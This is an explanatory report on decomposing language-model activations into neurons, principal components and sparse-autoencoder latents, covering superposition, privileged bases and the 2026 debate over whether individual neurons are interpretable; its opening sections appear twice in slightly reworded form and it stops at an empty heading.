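# Neurons, principal components and sparse autoencoders: decomposing neural network activations, and the limits of doing so

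## What it means to decompose a layer's activations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, or vector, to the next. Training, not a programmer, determines what those numbers stand for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from the numbers and weights inside it. Much of its work starts with a decomposition, in which researchers record the vectors at one layer, write each as a sum of simpler parts, and then ask what each part stands for.

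There are three standard ways to decompose a layer's activations. Researchers can read single neurons, use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which the recorded vectors vary most, or train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few entries in a long list of directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces PCA on hidden states back to 1991, when Elman used it to follow a small network's internal state as it processed a sentence word by word. By 2015 researchers were inspecting individual neurons in recurrent networks and finding some that tracked brackets, quotations or the length of a line. SAEs build on decades of work on sparse coding, but they reached language models with billions of parameters only by mid-2024.

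### The residual stream and the MLP layers

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a vector of *d* numbers. Each layer then adds its output to this vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. This running sum, one for each token position, is called the residual stream, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel.

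Two types of layer read from the stream and write back to it. Attention layers move information from one token position to another. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) work on each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies the residual-stream vector x by a matrix, which produces a longer vector. It then applies a nonlinear function to every entry of that longer vector. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A second matrix brings the result back down to *d* entries, and the layer adds it to the stream:

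h = ReLU(W_in x + b_in)

x_new = x + W_out h + b_out

The entries of h are the layer's neurons. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage, Nanda and their co-authors point out that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers together contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and everything those neurons pass on has to fit through the stream.

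An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer takes in or puts out at one token position. Running a model on many inputs and saving the activation at each position gives a matrix with *n* rows, one per position, and *d* columns. For example, a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, in a model whose stream has 1,280 dimensions, gives 131,072 rows and 1,280 columns. Researchers can record the hidden neurons in the same way, with one column per neuron. Studying a layer in isolation means working from this matrix alone, without the weights of later layers or the model's output.

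### One formula for three methods

All three methods approximate an activation x in the same form:

x ≈ b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_m d_m

Here b is a fixed offset, the direction vectors dᵢ are the same for every input, and the coefficients cᵢ change with the input. (Without an index, *d* is still the number of entries in x.) The set of directions is called the dictionary. If direction 17 stood for "this text is in French", c₁₇ would be large on French text and close to zero elsewhere.

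Any *d* linearly independent directions can reconstruct every activation perfectly, and there are infinitely many such sets, so accuracy alone cannot determine which directions to use. With more than *d* directions, the coefficients are ambiguous too. For example, three vectors of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, sum to zero, so d₁ can also be written as 2d₁ + d₂ + d₃ or 3d₁ + 2d₂ + 2d₃. Each method therefore needs a further rule, and that rule depends on an assumption about how the network stores information.

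| | Number of directions | Orthogonal? | Sparse coefficients? | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | One per neuron | Yes, they are the coordinate axes | Not required, though ReLU sets many to zero | The network assigns features to individual neurons |
| PCA | At most *d* | Yes | No, usually all are nonzero | The directions of greatest variance are the meaningful ones |
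| Sparse autoencoder | Chosen by the researcher, usually several times *d* | No | Yes, training pushes most to zero | Features are directions, and few are active on any one input |

For neurons, the formula is exact and b is zero, because any vector is the sum of the coordinate axes, each multiplied by the vector's entry for that axis. PCA sets b to the average activation and is exact with all *d* components, but people normally keep only the first few. An SAE almost always leaves an error. Its units are called latents, and each has a coefficient (its activation value) and a direction (its decoder direction). In the 120-degree example, a preference for sparse coefficients selects d₁ alone, because this uses one direction instead of three.

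### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network is supposed to represent, such as the language of a text or the presence of a dog in a picture. The formula above is useful for finding features only if the network stores them in a matching way. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that it does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the hypothesis into two parts: the network represents several features at once by adding their vectors, and it represents the intensity of a feature by the length of its vector. The features can be complicated functions of the input, because the hypothesis only requires the step from features to activations to be linear.

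A familiar example of a feature as a direction comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, that some are. Counterexamples refute the strong version as a general claim. For instance, language models place the days of the week and the months of the year around a circle, which takes two dimensions. Hardly any result could refute the weak version. Lee, Canby and colleagues therefore propose making the claim about one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one dataset.

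## What it means to decompose a layer's activations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called a vector, for the next layer to work on. Training, not a programmer, determines what those numbers stand for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from the numbers and weights inside it. Much of its work starts with a decomposition, in which researchers record the vectors at one layer, write each vector as a sum of simpler parts, and ask what each part stands for.

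There are three standard ways to decompose a layer's activations. Researchers can read single neurons, use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which the recorded vectors vary most, or train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few entries in a long list of directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces PCA on hidden states back to 1991, when Elman used it to follow a small network's internal state as it processed a sentence word by word. By 2015 researchers were inspecting individual neurons in recurrent networks and finding some that tracked brackets, quotations or line length. SAEs build on decades of work on sparse coding, but they reached models with billions of parameters only by mid-2024.

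### The residual stream and the MLP layers

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a vector of *d* numbers. Each layer adds its output to this vector, so at any depth the vector is the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. This running vector is called the residual stream, and there is one for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel.

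Two types of layer read from the stream and write back to it. Attention layers move information from one token position to another. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) work on each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies the residual-stream vector x by a matrix, which produces a longer vector. It then applies a nonlinear function to every entry of that longer vector. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A second matrix brings the result back down to *d* entries, and the layer adds it to the stream:

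h = ReLU(W_in x + b_in)

x_new = x + W_out h + b_out

The entries of h are the layer's neurons. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers together contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The stream has to carry everything those neurons pass on to later layers.

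An activation is the vector that a layer takes in or puts out at one token position. Running a model on many inputs and saving the activation at each position gives a matrix with *n* rows, one for each position, and *d* columns, one for each dimension of the vector. For example, a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, in a model whose residual stream has 1,280 dimensions, gives 131,072 rows and 1,280 columns. Researchers can record the hidden neurons in the same way, with one column for each neuron. Studying a layer in isolation means working from this matrix alone, without the weights of later layers or the model's output.

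### One formula for three methods

All three methods approximate an activation x in the same form:

x ≈ b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₘdₘ

Here b is a fixed offset, the vectors dᵢ are directions that stay the same for all inputs, and the coefficients cᵢ change with the input. (Without an index, *d* is still the number of entries in x.) The full set of directions is called the dictionary. If direction 17 stood for "this text is in French", c₁₇ would be large on French text and close to zero elsewhere.

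Accuracy alone doesn't determine which directions to use, because any *d* linearly independent directions reconstruct every activation perfectly, and there are infinitely many such sets. With more than *d* directions, the coefficients aren't unique either. For example, three unit vectors d₁, d₂ and d₃ in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, sum to zero, so d₁ can also be written as 2d₁ + d₂ + d₃ or 3d₁ + 2d₂ + 2d₃. Each method therefore needs a further rule, which relies on an assumption about how the network stores information.

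| | Number of directions | Orthogonal? | Sparse coefficients? | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | One per neuron | Yes, they are the coordinate axes | Not required, though ReLU sets many to zero | The network assigns features to individual neurons |
| PCA | At most *d* | Yes | No, usually all are nonzero | The directions of greatest variance are the meaningful ones |
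| Sparse autoencoder | The researcher's choice, usually several times *d* | Not required | Yes, training pushes most to zero | Features are directions, and few are active on any one input |

For neurons, the formula is exact and b is zero, because a vector is always the sum of the coordinate axes, each multiplied by the matching entry. PCA sets b to the average activation and is exact if all *d* components are kept, but people usually keep only the first few. Each unit of an SAE is called a latent. Its coefficient is its activation value, and its direction is its decoder direction. An SAE almost always leaves some error. In the 120-degree example, if we prefer sparse coefficients, we choose d₁ alone, which uses one direction instead of three.

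### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network is supposed to represent, such as the language of a text or the presence of a dog in a picture. The formula helps to find features only if the network stores them in a matching way, and the linear representation hypothesis claims that it does. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the hypothesis two parts: the network represents several features at once by adding their vectors, and it represents the intensity of a feature by the length of its vector. The step from features to activations has to be linear, but the features can be complicated functions of the input.

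Word vectors give a familiar example of features represented as directions, since "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, that some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version as a general claim. For instance, some language models arrange the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. Hardly any result could refute the weak version. They therefore propose testing the claim for one feature at a time, in a specified model, layer and dataset.

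How accurately a linear classifier detects a feature in a layer's activations can depend on how the feature is defined. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to its activations were only 62 to 75% accurate at telling white pieces from black ones, but 99% accurate at telling "my piece" from "your piece".

### Superposition

According to the superposition hypothesis, networks can store more than *d* features in a layer with *d* dimensions, along directions that overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced this effect in small networks trained to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then recover the list, with a ReLU as the last step. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only as many as it had dimensions and dropped the less important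 ones, much as PCA would. As the features became sparser, the network stored additional ones along overlapping directions, which networks without the ReLU never did.

The three directions at 120 degrees show why sparsity matters. Suppose each stands for a feature, and the network reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with its direction. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. The negative readings are interference, and a ReLU removes them. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, their readings drop to ½ each. If all three are active at equal strength, the activation is zero, which is indistinguishable from no feature being active.

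Suppose a layer has to store *m* features, of which at most *k* are active at once. Classical results on sparse signals show that on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough if the features are read with a nonlinear procedure. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that linear reading requires more dimensions. The number required grows roughly with the square of *k*, and on the order of k² log m is enough. In both cases, for a fixed *k*, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The proof also distinguishes the direction used to store a feature from the direction used to read it. The reading direction for "cat" has to be nearly orthogonal to the storage direction for "happy", but the two storage directions can overlap substantially.

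These theorems show that there is room for superposition, but not that trained language models use it. One argument that they do is based on polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that even features on orthogonal directions produce polysemantic neurons if those directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats SAEs as direct evidence of superposition, because they have extracted millions of interpretable features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, a model with far fewer dimensions. The count proves little by itself, since the researcher chooses the number of latents before training the SAE. Sharkey and colleagues consider it unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally valid or merely useful, and that still seems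 right.

### Why neurons have special axes and the residual stream does not

Reading activations one coordinate at a time makes sense only if the coordinate axes differ in some way from all other directions. When the architecture makes them differ, the layer has a privileged basis.

The hidden activations of an MLP layer have a privileged basis, the neuron axes, because the nonlinearity acts on each entry separately. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees to get (√2, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Rotating the neuron axes therefore changes what the layer computes. This may encourage features to line up with neurons, but it does not guarantee it.

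No such function acts on the residual stream itself. A layer reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix W. Suppose every matrix that writes to the stream also rotates its output by R, so that each stream vector x becomes Rx. If we replace each reading matrix W with WRᵀ, where Rᵀ undoes the rotation, the layer receives WRᵀRx = Wx, as before. The model behaves identically even though the entries of the stream have changed. Elhage and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the stream has no privileged basis. Each entry of a residual-stream vector is a standard coordinate. Some papers also call it a neuron, but nothing in this design sets its direction apart from any other.

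Real models differ slightly from this because they rescale the stream before each layer uses it. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, shows that the symmetry is exact under one common rescaling method, RMSNorm. An older method, LayerNorm, breaks the symmetry because it subtracts the mean and scales each coordinate separately (*Directions That Don't Drift*, 2026).

The training algorithm may also give a layer preferred axes. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and found that 20 to 60 of its 1,280 standard coordinates took extreme values in a typical layer. If the axes were arbitrary, large values should be spread over many coordinates. The outliers remained after the researchers swapped LayerNorm for a version without preferred axes, and rotating the whole model barely changed its performance.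 They considered the most likely remaining cause to be Adam, the training algorithm, because it scales each weight's update separately. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains this by imagining that a network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterward. Plain gradient descent would give the same model as training without the rotation, but Adam would give a different one.

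Any significance a standard coordinate gains this way seems not to carry over between training runs. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, and found that their residual-stream coordinates differed by what looked like a random rotation.

### Removing, copying and adding components

Once researchers have a component, they can change it and watch the output. Three interventions recur in the literature.

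Ablation removes a component from an activation and runs the rest of the network on what is left. In the notation above, x becomes x − cᵢdᵢ. A variant sets cᵢ to its average over a dataset instead of zero, which keeps the activation closer to values that normally occur in the network.

Patching copies an activation, or one component of it, from one run into another. A researcher might run a model on "The capital of Italy is", save the activation at one layer, and insert it at the same place while the model processes "The capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the patched activation carried the information that made the two answers differ. Patching a single component replaces only its coefficient cᵢ with the value from the other run.

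Steering adds or amplifies a component to change the output in an intended way, replacing x with x + αdᵢ, where α is the chosen strength. For example, amplifying one SAE latent in Claude 3 Sonnet made the model write about the Golden Gate Bridge.

When directions are not orthogonal, removing one from an activation can mean two different things. In the 120-degree example, let x = d₁ + d₂. Subtracting the component d₁ leaves d₂. Subtracting the projection of x onto d₁ leaves ½d₁ + d₂, because d₂ points partly opposite to d₁ and cancels half of it, so the projection is only ½d₁. If the directions are orthogonal, both operations give the same result.

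An activation can contain information that the network does not use. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it. If a classifier can predict a feature from an activation, that is evidence that the network has formed a representation of the feature. To get evidence that the network uses it, researchers have to intervene by changing the activation and measuring the effect.

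*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, applies a similar distinction to decomposition, between features of the activations and features of the model. A feature of the activations is a component that describes the statistics of a layer's recorded vectors, while a feature of the model is a component that the network's later computation uses. The post suggests finding features of the activations by looking for the shortest description of the recorded vectors, and features of the model by looking for the decomposition that makes the causal graph of the whole network simplest. The two kinds of feature can differ because activations may contain patterns from the data that no later layer uses. The rest of this report concerns whether neurons, principal components and SAE latents are features of the model or only features of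 the activations.

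## Single neurons as units of meaning

Interpreting single neurons requires no search for new directions, because the neurons are already part of the network. Each neuron also has a simple effect on later layers. The MLP layer multiplies the neuron's activation by a fixed vector, its column of W_out, and adds the result to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on.

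The network therefore computes with its neurons by construction, whereas it may not compute with principal components or SAE latents. Researchers still have to assume that a single neuron is a meaningful unit. If it is, a short description should cover the inputs on which the neuron matters, and should hold regardless of what the other neurons in the layer are doing. If the network instead represents each feature by a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns, describing neurons one at a time will miss the features.

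By 2023 many researchers had concluded that this assumption fails for language models. In autumn 2026 two studies from the interpretability company Goodfire reopened the question.

### How researchers read a neuron

The first step is to run the model on a large collection of text, record the neuron's activation at each token, and collect the passages where it is strongest. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) did this for the neurons of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, using 10,000 web texts. For each neuron, Foote kept the first 100 passages that reached at least 75% of its known maximum activation, instead of the strongest 100, to see more of the neuron's different behaviours.

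The passages that activate a neuron most strongly can be misleading, so researchers also look at passages from the rest of its activation range. In one GPT-2 neuron, examples of the main behaviour outnumbered examples of a rarer one by almost 50 to 1. Someone who read 20 examples at random would miss the rarer behaviour about two times in three.

To find such cases automatically, Foote grouped passages by how they activate a neuron. Before the nonlinearity, a neuron computes the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where the w's are its input weights and the x's are the entries of the incoming vector. Foote kept the products as a vector (w₁x₁, w₂x₂, …) and grouped passages whose vectors point in similar directions. Suppose w = (1, 1). The inputs (2, 0) and (0, 2) both give a sum of 2, but their vectors of products are at right angles, so the two passages go into different groups. One neuron in the seventh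 layer had six groups, including two about numbers of events.

The range can also have a negative end. Many current models have replaced ReLU with a gated design, in which two input matrices produce two numbers for each neuron and the layer multiplies them:

h = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)), which is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z. Because W_up x can have either sign, the neuron can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others. When it is negative, the layer adds the neuron's output vector with the sign reversed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) therefore counts each neuron's positive and negative ends, or poles, separately.

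Next, a person or a language model writes a description from the collected passages. An explainer model usually receives the text with the activation at each token. Some systems have the model propose many descriptions, then keep the one that scores best.

A neuron's description has to be scored on text that wasn't used to write the description. In a detection test, a judge (normally another language model) reads the description and a passage and predicts whether the neuron will fire. A simulation test is harder because the judge has to predict the neuron's activation at every token. Researchers can also have a model write text from the description and check whether the neuron fires on it.

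A neuron with an accurate description may still have little effect on the output. To measure the effect, researchers ablate the neuron and see how much the loss rises. (The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token.)

### The evidence that neurons mix meanings

Early researchers were optimistic about understanding single neurons. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and four co-authors examined InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and found neurons that they could understand, including some that had seemed impossible to interpret at first. They could also see how the network combines neurons. For example, it builds a circle detector from curve detectors, and a dog-head detector from detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so its researchers use "neuron" to mean a channel, which applies the same detector at every position in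 the image.

Two examples from InceptionV1 are evidence against treating single neurons as units of meaning. One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Elsewhere in the network, a car detector passed its signal to a set of neurons that seemed to respond to dogs. Olah and Cammarata interpreted this as superposition, meaning that the network had stored "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it.

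Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), researchers at Anthropic rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer language model out of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the same year, a group at OpenAI automated the procedure, using one language model to describe another's neurons. Cammarata, who started that project, reports that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

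A description that fits one dataset can also fail on another. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues reported this for Google's language model BERT and called it an interpretability illusion. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list it among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons. Foote describes the illusion in terms of activation strength, where the strongest examples, those that activate a neuron most, suggest a simple explanation and weaker ones reveal behaviours that it leaves out. The two effects are connected because the dataset determines which behaviour produces the strongest examples. If a neuron responds to both recipes and court rulings, its strongest examples in a collection of cookery books will all be recipes.

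A researcher may also make the opposite mistake and see a mixture where there is only one unfamiliar concept. A comment on the post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the hypothetical example of a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. A researcher who knew little thermodynamics would notice that it rises when the system gets warmer, and sometimes when two gases mix, and would call it polysemantic.

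### Goodfire's new reading of the old examples

Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argues in an October 2026 essay that he and much of the field misread this evidence. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news article about the essay, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. Its positive pole responds to the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame, the fronts of cars and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels activate the negative pole.

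Part of the original error came from visualising each neuron by synthesising a picture that maximised its activation. InceptionV1's training data contained many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in the synthetic pictures even when the neuron detected something else. Cammarata's team constrained the synthesis so that the pictures activated the network more as real images do.

The new description, "V shape", is more convincing because it also predicts responses to pictures without cats or cars, such as the flames and the fireboat. A phrase that covered only cats and cars would prove little, since almost any two things have something in common.

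According to Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons respond to objects that face the camera and have left-right symmetry. Cammarata's team traced gradients and ablated connections, and found that the car signal passes through these neurons to the circuits that classify both cars and dogs. Cammarata adds that no later neuron uses the combination that he and Olah had taken for a stored car, and that he knows of no second published circuit with the right structure.

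He blames the disorder in InceptionV1's deepest layers mainly on its architecture. Hardly any neurons in the last layer were interpretable when researchers first studied it. With design improvements like those in later networks, and the same model size and training data, he finds 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

Cammarata also tested whether a network with too few neurons packs unrelated features into the same ones. According to Leiphone, he cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable, and they covered broader categories than before. One of them, for curves and loops, replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This counts against arbitrary packing in that layer. But curves are common in pictures, and the toy models of superposition mainly stored rare features along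 overlapping directions, so a layer that has to represent many rare features would be a harder test.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends from what it already detects to something related, and from there to something else. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detects an arbitrary mixture of things.

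Such a chain is easy to invent afterwards. Leiphone gives the example of a hypothetical neuron that starts by responding to rapeseed flowers and ends up responding to broccoli, by way of yellow things, round things and things that live in flower fields. The claim is therefore much stronger when someone has watched the intermediate steps appear during training, as Cammarata says he has. Even then, a useful description has to list the branches, since nobody could predict "do it yourself" from "iy" alone.

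His main estimate is for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In what he calls preliminary audits, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. These figures are hard to compare directly with OpenAI's 1.7%, because the two estimates used different models, tools and standards for success, and his counts poles rather than whole neurons.

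### What the Goodfire measurements mean

The companion study from November 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more systematic. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which an MLP layer consists of many small MLPs (experts) and a router selects a few of them for each token.

They first tested how many neurons the model needs at a time. For each token, they kept the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. The set of neurons kept differs from token to token, so this result does not show that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons altogether. It also does not show that the kept neurons have clear meanings, since a neuron that fires rarely and strongly could still do so for several unrelated reasons.

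Tigges and colleagues analyze a neuron's meaning by grouping its strong activations according to the circuits the neuron takes part in. They trace which earlier neurons drive each activation and which later neurons use it, and call each group of similar circuits a mode. Most neurons have either a single mode or one mode with far more causal effect than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

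They then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions. Using a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test. A judge model given only the information that a neuron had something to do with ships could separate a passage about the Titanic from a random web page, but couldn't tell whether the neuron fires on ferries.

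The simulation test is a stricter test of a description. The judge predicts the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers insert these predictions into the model in place of the real activations. The score is the reduction in loss compared with ablating the neuron, as a share of the largest possible reduction. The average score was 73%, for strong activations only. For example, if ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that can be repaired, a score of 73% means that the predicted values bring the loss back down by about 0.0058.

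Agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something that drives the neurons. It is weaker evidence that they are complete, because text based on a description that omits a neuron's second behaviour could still activate the neuron extremely strongly through the first.

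### How much depends on the threshold, the text and the comparison

Both Goodfire studies concentrate on strong activations. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their effect on later layers when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that descriptions become less precise as activations get weaker. It is therefore reasonable to describe the extremes first, but the weak activations still matter, since zeroing them all at once raised the loss by 2.9%. An average rise of this size could also hide larger errors on a few kinds of text.

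The number of jobs a neuron has also depends on how weak an activation the researcher counts. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that responds to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the period. Another responds to Donald Trump, and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Cammarata acknowledges that whether these are one job or several is partly a matter of convention. When he counts only strong activations, he puts the share of poles that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97% in some samples, though he notes that the samples were small. The tool used can also affect the count. His team's software reported unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron because it examined only earlier text, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

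*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to both studies, examined whether the sparsity result holds for other models, using 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token, instead of fixing the number of neurons. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they use the whole MLP layer for every token.

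| Dense model family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token, all layers together | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Accounting for one predicted token takes a smaller share of the neurons in larger models, but a greater number of them. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Even with a perfect description of every neuron, a full account of one predicted token in the largest model would have 286,000 entries.

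The share for Goodfire's own model also depends on which neurons we count. Tigges and colleagues did not touch a shared expert that the model uses for every token. If we include it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not the published 7.8%, according to inneratom-ai's calculations. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share needed for the same loss to 12%, which is still sparse.

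Neurons may also look cleaner in mixture-of-experts models than they are in general. *The Expert Strikes Back* finds that this architecture pushes individual neurons toward single meanings. inneratom-ai suggests that some of the effect comes from the router, because an expert's neurons receive only the tokens routed to that expert. In two models, sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on token identity. The objection applies less to Cammarata's 90% estimate, because Qwen3-32B is a dense model, but that estimate relies on judgments about what counts as one job. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the estimate.

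*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), another reply, returns to the problem found with BERT and asks which texts Goodfire used, since an explanation of a neuron is most valuable when it predicts behaviour in situations nobody has examined. The post proposes tests on gibberish, jailbreak attempts, system prompts, rare tokens that cause strange behaviour, and made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A description that is 95% accurate on ordinary text could fail on any of these.

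Another test compares neurons with random directions in the same layer. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that in image classifiers, random combinations of neurons looked just as interpretable as single neurons. If that were true of language models, being able to describe neurons would not be evidence that the neuron axes are special. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute, but their scores of 95% and 73% are absolute and do not measure how much better a neuron does than a random direction.

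In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that the axes matter. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, chooses between singular and plural verbs in sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like does". They ranked the model's components by their estimated effect on this choice, left the top ones unchanged, and set all others of the same type to their average values. Keeping about 200 MLP neurons was enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly.

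When Arora and colleagues instead used the coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs (after multiplication by W_out), the circuits had to be about 100 times as large. They attribute the difference to the privileged basis of the hidden neurons. They also point out that earlier comparisons between neurons and SAEs had used the output coordinates as the baseline, which made neurons look much worse than they were. With an improved method of ranking components, circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of SAE latents.

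The findings of 200 neurons for verb agreement and 286,000 for a token in Gemma 3 are compatible, because Arora and colleagues needed to reproduce one difference between two verb forms, while inneratom-ai had to preserve the model's entire prediction. Single neurons currently seem much more practical for explaining a specific behaviour than for explaining everything a model does on a token.

### Using other layers to decide what a neuron means

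Much of the new evidence comes from looking beyond the layer that contains the neuron. The modes that Tigges and colleagues describe depend on earlier and later neurons. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) had already used circuits to separate the meanings of polysemantic neurons in image models. Arora and colleagues rank neurons by following gradients back from the output. All of these analyses need more than the recorded activations of one layer.

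Knowing how a neuron affects the model's output can reveal a connection between inputs that look unrelated. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that fires both on text about password cracking and on text about who wrote the Gospels. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention what these inputs share. In both cases, the neuron makes the token "John" more likely, for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper in one and for the writer of the fourth Gospel in the other.

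Shone and Dunlap looked for neurons that contribute two unrelated concepts to the output at the same time, and found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their standard is narrower than the usual one, which considers only the inputs that activate a neuron. The John neuron is polysemantic by the usual definition but not by theirs. Their definition suits someone who wants to know how the neuron affects the model's answer, but someone who uses the neuron to detect password cracking will still get false positives from text about Bible study.

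In Shone and Dunlap's practical tests, neurons mostly beat keyword search and similarity search at spotting harmful text, but classifiers that had learned from labelled examples mostly beat the neurons. When used as steering vectors, neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, because no single neuron stored the fact. Most of these neurons had meanings related to the fact, so a researcher could still interpret them.

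### Why neurons do not decompose the residual stream

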